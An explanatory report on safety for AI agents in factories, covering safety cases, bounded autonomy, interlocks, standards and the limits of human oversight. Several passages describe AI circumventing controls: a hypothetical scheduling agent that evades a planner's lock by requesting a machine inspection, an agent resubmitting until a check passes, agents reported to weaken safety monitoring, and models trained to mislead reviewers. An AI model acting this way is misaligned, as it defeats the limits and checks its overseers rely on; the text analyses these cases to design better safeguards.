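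OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November and covers a model from research through use by staff to public release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) summarises it in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*. A model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold release. The company uses four layers of protection: alignment, isolation, filters that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. During research it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm.

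Engineers also use layers, and they know that layers are easy to overrate. If each of four layers missed one dangerous event in ten and they failed independently, only one event in 10,000 would get through. But if one event in 100 has a cause that defeats every layer, at least that many get through, 100 times as many as before. Reviewers of such a safety case should spend less time on how good each layer is and more on what the layers have in common. If all four depend on people under the same pressure to release, the drift that Carlucci and colleagues describe would be one cause that defeats them all.

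Mylius cites Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases because it is so difficult to secure the models well enough and to rule out scheming, in which a model hides its aims from its developers. Mylius replies that a systematic search for hazards is worthwhile even if a company releases a model without such a case, because decision-makers will at least have a better idea of the risk.

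Safety arguments also differ in who checks them. Oil companies submit theirs to a regulator that can refuse them, while the reviewers with a veto at OpenAI are its own senior leaders. OpenAI's guidelines do provide for auditors with enough access to verify the argument, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that a pilot scheme for outside evaluators appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would grant. An assessor who can see only part of the evidence can check that the argument is coherent but cannot confirm that the system is safe.

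Safety cases for AI also go out of date quickly. The furnace cut-off will fail at roughly the same rate next year, so its certificate can stay valid for a long time. A model in training changes every day, and a new security flaw can make a claim false after the reviewers have signed it. OpenAI's guidelines call for a plan to pause every affected training run as soon as someone discovers a problem that might invalidate the case.

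## Bounded autonomy in factories and in AI agents

A safety case stays valid longer if little of its argument depends on the AI model. Engineers can arrange this by letting the model decide only within limits that are fixed in advance and stay the same for each new version. They call this bounded autonomy. The rescheduling agent in the metal-parts factory, for example, might be free to put jobs in any order on six machines, but unable to edit due dates, start a machine or move a job that a planner has locked.

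Autonomy is different from automation. Henkel and colleagues cite a definition by David Kaber, a human factors researcher, who doesn't treat autonomy as the highest level of automation. Kaber's conditions are viability, independence and self-governance, which roughly mean that the system can keep working in its environment, doesn't need help, and decides for itself how to pursue its goals. A fully automated furnace controller may meet the first two conditions but not the third, because its designer chose both the target and the rule for reaching it.

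A bounded system is also different from a weak one. *AI Agents and Agentic AI* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition from OpenAI in which how "agentic" a system is depends on how complex its goals and surroundings are, how well it adapts to surprises and how far it acts without people. Most of these factors describe what the system can do, but a boundary applies to the last, the only one that is mainly about what people let the system do.

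Zhang gives an example of weakness from a 2025 benchmark. After further training on industrial tasks, a robot model called π0 succeeded at about 60% of simple grasps and misplaced parts by up to 2.2 centimetres in precise work. Such a robot lacks the skill to secretly reassemble a gearbox, but no restriction forbids it. One way to tell whether a factory is relying on weakness or on restrictions is to imagine replacing the model with a much better one. If the new model could do something dangerous that the old one couldn't, the factory was relying on weakness, and the protection may disappear with the next software update.

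### Fixed messages and fixed objectives

Factories used software agents long before language models. A common design is the contract net. When a machine breaks down, the agent for the interrupted job announces the job to the other machines' agents. Each bids a finishing time or declines, and the job goes to the best bid. The designer has fixed the types of message, the order in which agents may send them, the vocabulary and the quantity to optimise. An agent decides only whether to bid and what to offer.

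Zhang calls this "thin autonomy", meaning independent decisions within a fixed protocol. It is fairly easy to check because five types of message allow at most $5^4 = 625$ sequences of four messages, and the protocol rules out most of them. The numbers inside a bid add more possibilities, but ordinary software can reject a finishing time that is out of range. Engineers can check the remaining cases to show that no exchange ends with, for example, two jobs on the same machine.

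Under "thick autonomy", the agent partly generates or changes the protocol while it runs. It can express a need its designer had no word for, propose a way around a tool that has failed in a new way, or renegotiate a sub-goal that no longer makes sense. After the breakdown, such an agent might suggest doing half the operation on an old manual lathe and ask whether anyone on the night shift can use it. A contract net has no message for that question. But a 20-word message from a 10,000-word vocabulary could take $10^{80}$ forms, most of them nonsense, which is too many for anyone to check.

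Zhang's argument follows from this difference. Designers of the older agents largely solved their safety problems by bounding the set of possible messages. A thick agent expands that set as it operates, so designers can't check every possible message in advance, and the old solution doesn't apply.

The conclusion is slightly too strong, because engineers can still force a foundation model's output into a fixed form, for example by accepting only a table of jobs, machines and start times. The model may reason about using the old lathe, but if the lathe isn't in the table of machines, the suggestion has no effect. In effect, the agent has thick autonomy in its reasoning but thin autonomy in its output. Zhang considers a similar system, which translates requests in ordinary language into a fixed set of programmed actions, and doesn't count it as a full example of the new kind of manufacturing.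 So the old solution still works for any output that engineers are willing to keep narrow, but the factory gives up some of the flexibility it bought the agent for. Zhang regards how to divide the work between the agent and conventional systems as an unsolved problem.

### What the published agents do

Most of the 88 industrial agents that Henkel and colleagues analysed do little that would test these limits, and few had been deployed. They compared the purposes of these systems with those in an earlier survey of conventional agents and digital twins (running simulations of real equipment). Helping users made up 31% of the purposes they recorded but didn't appear in the earlier survey. Planning fell from 36% to 6.5%, and scheduling from 15% to 5%. Only three of the 88 systems showed any ability to negotiate, which is the main activity in a contract net.

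Henkel and colleagues suggest that unreliable output may explain the retreat from planning. They counted 308 mentions of limitations in the papers. The most common, with 44 mentions, was doubt about whether results would hold elsewhere, for example because researchers had tested a system only in simulation or at a single site. Hallucination and unstable output had 33 mentions, poor or scarce data also had 33, and cost and delay had 29. Sensitivity to the wording of prompts had 22, and agents that misused tools or produced code or plans that wouldn't run had 17.

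These counts show which problems researchers chose to mention, not how serious each one is. They are also becoming dated, because Henkel and colleagues searched the literature in September 2025 and models have improved a great deal since then. Better models should hallucinate less, but they don't do much to overcome the limits of results from a single site.

All 88 systems in the survey count as "encapsulated", which a safety researcher could take to mean that their behavior is bounded. Henkel and colleagues assigned this property by definition, because other software communicates with a model through prompts and can't see its internal states. Encapsulation in this sense hides the inside of the agent from everything else but doesn't limit the agent's outputs.

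Ren and colleagues (Lei Ren's group in Beijing, not Yinwang Ren's in Auckland) set out five levels of industrial agent in their October 2026 survey:

| Level | What the agent does | What stays with people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool assistance | Finds documents, does calculations, runs software on instruction | Setting objectives and making final decisions |
| 2. Task execution | Completes a well-defined task in several steps | Anything unexpected or outside the task |
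| 3. Scenario expertise | Plans and adjusts within one area, such as scheduling or fault diagnosis | Confirming safety-critical or consequential decisions |
| 4. Cross-process autonomy | Coordinates several lines, machines and information systems | Major failures, high-risk operations, anything beyond the authorised limits |
| 5. Self-evolution | Improves its own knowledge, strategies and skills | Setting constraints, validating changes, governance |

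The metal-parts factory's agent does level 3 work, but it sends schedules at two in the morning without confirmation. That breaks the scheme if moving a rush order is "consequential", and the factory has to decide whether it is.

The scale also combines ability with permission, since an agent rises through it by becoming more capable and by needing people less. A factory can separate the two, for example by limiting a model capable of level 4 work to retrieving documents. A cautious engineer might prefer this to a weaker model with more freedom. From level 2 upwards, something also has to detect when a situation is outside the agent's limits. If the agent has to do this itself, the boundary is only as reliable as the agent's judgement.

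### A fixed layer beneath one that proposes

Engineers therefore prefer to put the limit in a separate part of the system. Usually, the AI model proposes an action, and a simpler layer of conventional software and hardware allows or blocks it. A safety assessor can analyse this layer completely. In Ren and colleagues' architecture, for example, the agent calls tools that have defined inputs and access permissions, a verification module checks its proposals against physical and operational limits, and each machine's own control logic and interlocks still apply to any command it receives.

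Speed is another reason for the design. Zhang points out that industrial control depends on fixed cycle times, whereas foundation models are slow and their delays have no firm upper limit. Few engineers would want a language model in a loop that has to respond every ten milliseconds, even if the model's answers were always correct.

Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, work through the case of a ship taking on compressed hydrogen when a pipe starts to leak in a closed room. Hydrogen can burn once it makes up about 4% of the air. An AI system estimates the size of the leak from the first sensor readings and forecasts how the gas will spread, with confidence bounds, so that operators can act early. Separately, a conventional logic unit shuts everything down when the measured concentration reaches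 the flammable limit.

If the forecast is too high, the operators may interrupt the refuelling unnecessarily. If it is too low, they lose their early warning, but the shutdown still happens. The argument that the ship is safe therefore doesn't require proof that the forecast is accurate. This matters because Flehmig and colleagues tested the forecasts on data from an experimental channel, not a ship, and the average error was nearly twice the precision of the sensors.

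However, the forecast and the shutdown use the same sensors in this design. The AI system can't interfere with the shutdown, but one faulty sensor could make both fail at once. Engineers would treat this as a common cause failure, like the two furnace cut-offs that the same heat disables. They shouldn't count the forecast and the shutdown as independent layers of protection unless the two have separate sensors.

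Flehmig and colleagues base the design on TR 5469, a technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. The report classifies AI systems by how they are used and by how well existing methods can deal with them. Its six usage levels run from A1, where an AI system makes automated decisions inside a safety-related system, to D, where it has no part in the safety function and is separated well enough to have no effect on it. The technology classes run from I, for systems that engineers can develop and review with existing functional safety methods, to III, for systems that they can't. A large language model would probably be in class III. The hydrogen forecaster is at usage level D, where the existing methods are enough because the safety function contains no AI.

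The report also suggests three arrangements that designers can combine. In the metal-parts factory, they might look like this:

- **A conventional backup.** If a detector finds that the agent has produced no valid schedule, a dispatching rule takes over.
- **A supervisor with limits.** A table records which parts each machine can hold, and conventional software rejects any schedule that contradicts it.
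- **Several models and a vote.** Three models each produce a schedule, and the system uses one only if at least two agree that it is valid.

The vote is the weakest of these for language models, because all three might misread dimensions in inches.

A supervisor has a less obvious weakness when the thing it supervises can try again. In Ren and colleagues' design, a failed request can prompt the agent to replan, which is sensible if a machine is merely busy. But suppose that the software check wrongly accepts one unsafe schedule in 1,000, and that the agent keeps submitting different unsafe schedules until one passes. If the attempts are independent, the chance that one gets through within 100 tries is

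$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 9.5\%.$$

The agent needn't intend harm, since persistence alone has the same effect. An engineer could switch to the dispatching rule after three rejections, which reduces the chance to about 0.3%. A sensor on the clamps would be better, because it detects whether the part fits regardless of how many schedules the agent has tried.

### What the rules require

None of the main documents bans AI agents from factories. They do treat AI inside a safety function very differently from AI outside one.

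ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is a technical report, so it gives information but sets no requirements. It notes that mature functional safety standards don't deal with AI and that some explicitly forbid it. It also explains that a model that keeps learning is hard to approve because its behaviour gradually moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested, which undermines the evidence for its safety. This would rule out most level 5 agents as safety devices. Flehmig and colleagues note that online updating is acceptable at usage level D, so a factory might still let an agent improve its own scheduling, as long as the interlocks don't learn.

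A successor series that sets requirements is in development. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's project page for Part 1, lists requirements on AI within safety functions, on conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, and on AI that helps to design safety functions. According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint working group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing the series, so the two communities at least have to agree on its wording. The comment period for a draft of the worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed in April 2026, and Flehmig and colleagues still described the series as under development in October.

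The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, which is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, requires a form of bounded autonomy. If a machine has "self-evolving" behaviour and some autonomy, its control system must not make it act beyond its defined task and movement space. People must also be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. If self-evolving machine learning performs a safety function, an independent body must assess it, which gives manufacturers a good reason to keep learning out of safety functions.

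A limit on "movement space" works for a robot arm because an engineer can draw that space on the floor. A rescheduling agent doesn't move, so its limit would depend entirely on how the manufacturer defined its task. An agent that runs on an office server may not even count as part of a machine.

Government guidance is more direct about language models. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* for owners of critical infrastructure. Operational technology is the hardware and software that runs physical processes. The agencies advise that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", citing hallucination and doubts about whether AI is reliable enough to make critical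 decisions alone.

The agencies' advice is narrow because they define "safety" as functional safety. Choosing which order goes first isn't a safety decision in that sense. Neither is sending a heavy shaft to a machine, if an interlock will stop the machine when the clamps don't fit. Without the interlock, only the schedule protects the operator, and the agent is making the kind of decision the agencies warn against. Whether an agent is acceptable can therefore depend on whether the workshop's machines have such interlocks.

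CISA also describes where AI usually sits in the Purdue model, a standard way of dividing industrial systems into levels. Sensors and motors are at level 0, local controllers at level 1, manufacturing execution systems at level 3, and business systems at levels 4 and 5. Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, while language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the factory. The rescheduling agent writes directly to the execution system, so it puts a language model at least one level closer to the machines than usual. The guidance doesn't forbid this, but the owner would have more to justify.

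### When the agent writes the controller's code

The layered design depends on the agent being unable to change the layer beneath it. That is harder to guarantee if the factory also uses an agent to write code for its controllers, which is a natural job for a model that programs well.

Suppose a light curtain stands 30 centimetres in front of a press, and the press stops 0.15 seconds after something breaks the beam. Engineers often assume that a hand moves at 1.6 metres per second, so it travels

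$$1.6 \times 0.15 = 0.24 \text{ metres}$$

before the press stops, which leaves 6 centimetres to spare. Dust keeps interrupting the beam, and the manager asks the agent to reduce the false stops. The agent adds a filter that ignores interruptions shorter than 0.1 seconds. The press now takes 0.25 seconds to stop, and a hand can travel 40 centimetres in that time, so it reaches the press while the press is still closing.

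The new program is short, readable and deterministic. If a technician tests it by holding a rod in the beam, the press will stop. The danger comes from code that works and does what the manager asked. Henkel and colleagues' survey includes complaints about agents that write invalid code, but invalid code here would have failed before anyone switched the press on.

Code has the advantage over live decisions that it stays the same until someone changes it. Engineers can review it for a week and prove that the stopping time never exceeds 0.1875 seconds, the time a hand needs to cover 30 centimetres. The agent's autonomy then ends before the press starts. This works if somebody has written down the time limit and the agent can't edit it. Many factories would go further and keep the light curtain on a separate safety controller that the agent can't access, so the agent writes only the production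 code. A safety assessor would insist on something like this, because the assessor's approval applies to a particular program and doesn't cover the agent's revisions.

### Permissions that combine

An agent that reaches outside software is harder to bound, even when each permission looks harmless. Suppose the rescheduling agent may not move a job that a planner has locked to machine 4. The lock lapses if the machine goes out of service, since the job must then run elsewhere. The agent may also message a maintenance agent, which can take machines out of service for inspection. The rescheduling agent could therefore get around the lock by requesting an inspection of machine 4.

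Suppose a rush order would fit well on machine 4, but the planner has locked another job to that machine. The scheduling agent writes that the machine may need an inspection, the maintenance agent takes it out of service for an hour, and the lock lapses. The scheduling agent then moves the locked job elsewhere and schedules the rush order first on machine 4 after the inspection. Neither agent has broken a rule, but the lock has failed to keep the planner's job in place. In a contract net, this could happen only if a designer had created a message type for requesting inspections.

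The factory can close this gap by making the lock survive an inspection, but someone has to think of the problem first. Adding a general instruction instead, such as "respect the planner's decisions", would set a weaker limit than a permission does, because the agent has to interpret the instruction, and the agent is what the factory is trying to limit. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. An access control that blocked those agents from changing the monitoring wouldn't have depended on how they read their instructions.

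### How much the designers have to foresee

AI safety researchers object to bounded autonomy because a boundary is based on what its designers foresaw. The designers of the lock considered an agent that moves a job directly, but not one that gets the job moved by having a machine inspected. A more capable agent will find more of these indirect routes, so the same boundary offers less protection as models improve. Testing the boundary with today's model doesn't show that it will hold against later ones, because today's model may have missed a route.

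Engineers can reply that they don't have to foresee how an error will arise if they can catch it where it ends up. The wrong shaft might be sent to a machine because of a misread drawing, a false message from another agent, sabotage or many other causes. In every case the shaft ends up in a set of clamps, so one sensor there can catch it. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) makes a similar case for road vehicles. It describes a monitor that engineers derive from formal safety requirements. If the AI component fails without any sign of trouble, the monitor is supposed to detect the failure and put the vehicle into a safe state, so the safety case can rest on the monitor.

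This reply is strong for physical harm, where energy has to reach a person through a limited number of machines. Engineers still need some foresight, because a monitor checks only the requirements that somebody has written, but a century of accident reports helps them list the ways a press can hurt someone. The reply is weaker for harm that doesn't pass through a machine. If the agent sends a customer's confidential drawings to a subcontractor to get a job done on time, no interlock will trip. The factory can block outgoing files, but then the agent can't use subcontractors.

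An agent's boundaries can also change over time. After 3,000 good schedules, a manager may reasonably let the agent order materials as well, and later let it choose suppliers. Ren and colleagues' five levels make this progression look natural. But good schedules are very little evidence of how the agent will deal with a supplier who offers a discount for paying in advance, and the manager would be extending its permissions without having tested this. An engineer who made a comparable change to a press would have to repeat the hazard analysis before restarting it, and the same rule could apply whenever a factory gives an agent a new permission.

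## The human in the loop as a safeguard

A company that gives an AI agent more permissions will often promise to keep a human in the loop. That phrase covers several different jobs. In the metal-parts factory, the night supervisor could do any of these:

- **Approve.** No new schedule takes effect until the supervisor accepts it.
- **Supervise.** Schedules take effect at once, while the supervisor watches and may step in.
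- **Audit.** The supervisor sets the agent's goals and limits, then reviews a record of what it did.
- **Take over.** The agent runs the night alone and calls the supervisor only in an emergency.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a person who approves as in the loop, one who supervises as on the loop, and one who audits as over the loop. Each can catch different mistakes. An approver can stop a heavy shaft from going to the wrong machine. An auditor learns of that mistake too late to stop it, but may notice that the agent has neglected one customer's orders for a month, which no single schedule would show. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) adds that someone who approves only an overall plan can't catch an error in its details.

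*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts a classification by Baum and Laux, who think approving and supervising differ in kind. An approver is part of the process, which produces nothing without their approval, while a supervisor stands outside it and can correct it. On their account, an approver who approves everything without checking it provides no oversight, even though the factory has a signature for every schedule.

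### How industry uses the phrase

Industry 5.0 papers usually start from the principle that AI should support workers. *Human-centric artificial intelligence towards Industry 5.0* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a typical example, says AI systems should enhance human abilities and not replace people. Vendors say similar things. In *Pairing industrial AI autonomy and human control* (2026), an MIT Technology Review Insights article produced in partnership with the software company AVEVA, AVEVA's product chief says that "supervisory means there's a human in the middle". The trade site IIoT World advises manufacturers to involve people closely at first and give an AI agent more autonomy as operators build confidence. Practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), including one who spoke about the energy industry, expect much the same progression. These statements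 are evidence of what companies intend and how they sell it, but not of whether the people catch errors.

Reviews suggest that few studies have checked whether a human in the loop works as a safeguard. *Human-in-the-loop and large language models in smart manufacturing* (Sadeqi Bajestani, Mun and Kim, 2026) reviewed 180 studies, 76 of which applied language models or other generative AI in manufacturing. The studies often mentioned a human in the loop but seldom specified how the person's judgement would affect the system. Operators mostly wrote prompts or supervised passively. *Human-centred AI in industry 5.0* (Passalacqua, Pellerin and colleagues) analysed 67 articles, found that trust in AI and worker autonomy were understudied, and called for more experiments.

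In *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0*, Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo (2026) looked for a factory system that senses how tired or overloaded workers are, adjusts the schedule and lets the workers respond. They found no validated example in a core set of 39 papers, though companies may have unpublished systems. The result bears only indirectly on oversight, because a factory can supervise an AI agent without measuring workers' fatigue or workload.

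Manufacturing also has an older tradition that casts doubt on using human oversight as a safeguard. Under the lean-production principle of jidoka, a machine should detect its own faults and stop. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025) notes that, on this principle, needing a person to watch a machine is a sign of poor maintenance or poorly organised work.

### Bainbridge's ironies

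The best-known argument against relying on a watchful operator appeared in a control engineering journal, *Automatica*. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about process plants and aircraft in which a computer handles normal operation and a person takes over when something goes wrong. The argument of Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, goes roughly like this:

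1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operator gets whatever is left, and also has to monitor the computer and take over if it fails.
2. Manual skills fade without practice. A formerly expert operator who takes over may overcorrect and send the process swinging around its target.
3. Knowledge of the process fades too, and people develop it only by using it and seeing the results.
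4. The operator also needs to know what the process is doing at the moment. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, and an emergency doesn't allow time for it.
5. Even a highly motivated person can't keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens.
6. The company installed the computer because it makes these decisions better than the operator, so the operator can't check them as they happen.

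Automation leaves people with a task that, in Bainbridge's view, only someone already in active control can do. Operators get less practice as automation improves, so the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training.

Most of this applies to the night supervisor. After a year of good schedules from the agent, the supervisor may be slow at planning a night by hand and may not know why many of the jobs are where they are in the schedule. The half-hour limit is less certain to apply, because it comes from laboratory studies of people watching for rare signals, and reading a schedule is more varied work.

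Bainbridge also noticed that a controller can hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a lathe is wearing out and slows a little every night. The agent moves jobs to other machines, so the orders still go out on time. When the workshop runs out of spare capacity, the supervisor suddenly has to deal with a failing lathe and a full order book.

One traditional way to keep operators attentive was to make them log the readings. Bainbridge objected that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". People can click an approval button just as inattentively. Bainbridge preferred other remedies, such as alarms, automation that fails obviously, simulator practice, and a short period of manual control in each shift. A factory could adapt the last of these by having planners schedule one night a week themselves and accepting a few more late orders. If a person must check a computer's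 decisions in detail, the computer should also use methods and a pace that the person can follow, even if these are less efficient.

### What people miss

Psychologists later measured some of these effects, including complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less closely because it usually works. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) had volunteers do flight-simulation tasks while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers noticed about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, compared with about four fifths when its reliability kept changing.

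Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of looking for other evidence. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the system didn't flag. Linda Skitka and colleagues (1999) measured errors of omission in a simulated flight task. Students with an automated aid responded to 59% of the events that the aid did not flag, while students without one responded to 97% of them.

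A recent experiment with a coding agent is closer to the work that AI companies now delegate. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short Python tasks each. The agent wrote the code, and participants could inspect it, test it or ask the agent about it before handing it over. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others, an obvious defect made the automatic checks fail, and in the remaining two, the code had a silent defect that the checks missed. The researchers had told all participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

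Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners caught 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This is a problem for factories that plan to give an agent more autonomy as operators gain confidence, because the operators may be just as confident when they are missing errors.

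Seeing a failure helped only briefly, if at all. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These groups are small, and the tasks varied widely in difficulty. Participants improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions turned out. Feedback on actual results therefore seems more useful than a general warning, though practice may explain part of the improvement.

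The experiment may understate the problem in ordinary work, since two thirds of the tasks contained a defect and the participants knew that researchers were watching them. It may also overstate the problem, since most participants were not expert programmers and they were checking code for a study rather than for a product they would have to maintain.

Other studies show that the size of the effect depends on the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong labels when doing so took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US Military Academy with one from the general public and reports automation bias rates of only 9.0% and 3.9%. However, the study counted only errors of commission, and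 participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI system's. Asking people to decide first is a known way to reduce over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. Explanations from the AI system are less dependable because they can increase over-reliance, though they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

### Approvals per hour

The number of approvals matters as well. Suppose the night supervisor can spend half of each hour, or 1,800 seconds, on approving the agent's schedule changes, and divides this time evenly. With $n$ changes per hour, each gets $t = 1{,}800/n$ seconds. Suppose also that the supervisor is equally likely to spot an error in any second of looking, and that it takes 30 seconds on average. The share of errors caught is then

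$$1 - e^{-t/30}.$$

If 1% of the changes contain an error, an eight-hour shift looks like this:

| Changes per hour | Seconds for each | Errors caught | Errors missed per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 86% | 0.3 |
| 60 | 30 | 63% | 1.8 |
| 120 | 15 | 39% | 5.8 |
| 300 | 6 | 18% | 19.6 |

When the agent makes ten times as many changes, the supervisor misses about 60 times as many errors, even though the agent is no less accurate and the supervisor works just as hard.

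The 30-second figure is invented, and some checks take far longer. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Repairs probably account for some of the difference, but a reviewer at the slower pace would still finish fewer than six tasks an hour. The formula also leaves out fatigue and the habit of trusting an agent that is right 99% of the time. It may exaggerate the effect of hurrying, since *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that studies disagree about whether time pressure increases automation bias.

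The supervisor can catch more errors by reviewing fewer changes. Suppose ordinary software sorts the 300 hourly changes and sends the supervisor only the 30 riskiest, such as those that move a heavy part or a locked job. The supervisor then has a minute for each and, if these 30 contain 90% of the errors, catches 78% of all errors instead of 18%. The sorting rule is then part of the safeguard, so the agent shouldn't be able to change it or decide which of its own changes are risky.

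Many AI agents ask for approval far more often than this. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to the requests they accept. They argue that current agents wear down the abilities that oversight requires, and that developers should treat the needs of overseers as seriously as the agent's capabilities. They suggest building in pauses at important decisions, rotating reviewers, and giving them practice to keep up their skills.

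### When the agent knows more, or learns what passes

In the cases so far, a supervisor with enough time and attention could have spotted any error. AI safety researchers worry about two cases in which time and attention aren't enough.

The agent may know more than its overseer. Suppose it has compared five years of delivery records and proposes running a rush order on a machine that nobody normally uses for that part. If the supervisor rejects everything that looks odd, the factory loses much of the agent's benefit, but if the supervisor accepts odd proposals because the agent is usually right, the approval adds no protection.

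In 1983, Bainbridge called monitoring a computer's decisions "an impossible task" for a person. But the computers Bainbridge described followed rules that engineers had fully specified and could check beforehand, which isn't possible with a foundation model. A factory can check a scheduling decision by waiting a few days to see whether the order was late. That doesn't work for decisions whose results take decades to appear, such as the layout of a chemical plant, or for errors that must not happen even once.

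The other worry is that people's approval often feeds back into training. Suppose 10,000 schedules contain 50 obvious errors, of which the supervisor catches 90%, and 50 subtle ones, of which the supervisor catches 10%. The supervisor therefore rejects 50 schedules and lets 50 bad ones through. Now suppose that training on these rejections makes each kind of error rarer in proportion to how often the supervisor catches it. Obvious errors fall by 90% and subtle ones by 10%. After two rounds of this, the figures for 10,000 schedules are:

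| | Rejected | Bad schedules let through |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 |
| After one round | 9 | 41 |
| After two rounds | 4.5 | 36.5 |

The agent has improved, but much less than it seems to have. Rejections have fallen by 91%, while the errors that reach the workshop have fallen by only 27%. A manager who looks at the rejection rate might reasonably decide that the agent no longer needs a supervisor. This can happen without the agent deceiving anyone, because training has removed mainly the errors that people could see.

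A model might also learn to make its errors harder to see. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested this with ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The training made models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. Reviewers with only a few minutes per answer became more likely to accept wrong ones, by 24% on questions about a text and 18% on programming problems. Reviewers with an hour might have done better, but few companies would pay for that much time.

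Mitchell and colleagues describe the same loop in deployed agents, where careless approvals can become training data for the next model. They also cite evidence that chatbots side with their users more often than other people would, and that users prefer chatbots that do this.

### Using AI to check AI

Scalable oversight research tries to solve both problems by using AI to help people judge AI. In critique, a second model looks for flaws and a person checks whether they are real. In debate, two models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. Both methods assume that people find it easier to check an error someone has pointed out than to find it themselves. In the approvals example, suppose a critic model marks the suspicious line in each schedule and cuts the average time to spot an error from 30 seconds to 5. At 300 changes an hour, the supervisor would then catch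 70% of errors, up from 18%.

Debate has worked well in some experiments. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked people questions about stories that only the debating models could read. People who judged a debate answered 88% of the questions correctly, compared with 60% for those without help. The debaters could quote the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. A supervisor who hears two arguments about an unusual schedule may not have evidence that is as easy to verify.

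Results are worse when the overseer is much weaker than the system. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) tested weaker models as overseers of stronger ones in four games, and measured the gap between them in Elo, the rating system used in chess. When the stronger model was 400 points ahead, a gap at which the stronger chess player scores about ten points out of eleven, the overseer succeeded 52% of the time in debate. Its success rate was below 14% in each of the other three games, one of which involved finding a backdoor hidden in code. Models have changed a lot since both studies, so the exact figures are less informative than the difference between tasks.

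A critic may also share the agent's blind spots, such as errors in dimensions given in inches. A supervisor who has learned to look only at marked lines will then miss those errors. Bainbridge raised a similar problem with alarms. Operators need them because they can't watch everything, but then who notices when the alarm system isn't working? The factory could regularly test its critic with known errors, as technicians test a furnace cut-off.

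### The EU's oversight duty

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs, stay alert to automation bias, and intervene or override the system. The Act doesn't set a minimum share of errors overseers must catch. Mitchell and colleagues complain that such rules barely address whether people can realistically do all this at each decision.

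The duty does not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and the management of workers. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

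Machinery is one of those products. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a machine that needs outside assessment. Machine builders have objected to complying with both the Act and the Machinery Regulation, so manufacturers should check how the amended text applies to their products. The Machinery Regulation's oversight rule for self-evolving machines is due to apply sooner, from January 2027.

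The rescheduling agent would probably not count as a safety component if interlocks protect the operators. It might still become high-risk if it started to assign jobs to operators according to their past performance, because it would then be managing workers.

A factory can test now whether its supervisor would meet such a duty. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs testing like any other. The metal-parts factory could slip 50 schedules with known errors into the supervisor's queue over several weeks, while software keeps them from reaching the machines. If the supervisor catches 20, the true catch rate is probably between about 27% and 55%, so the safety case shouldn't assume 90%. Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. The supervisor should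 therefore know that some of the errors are tests.

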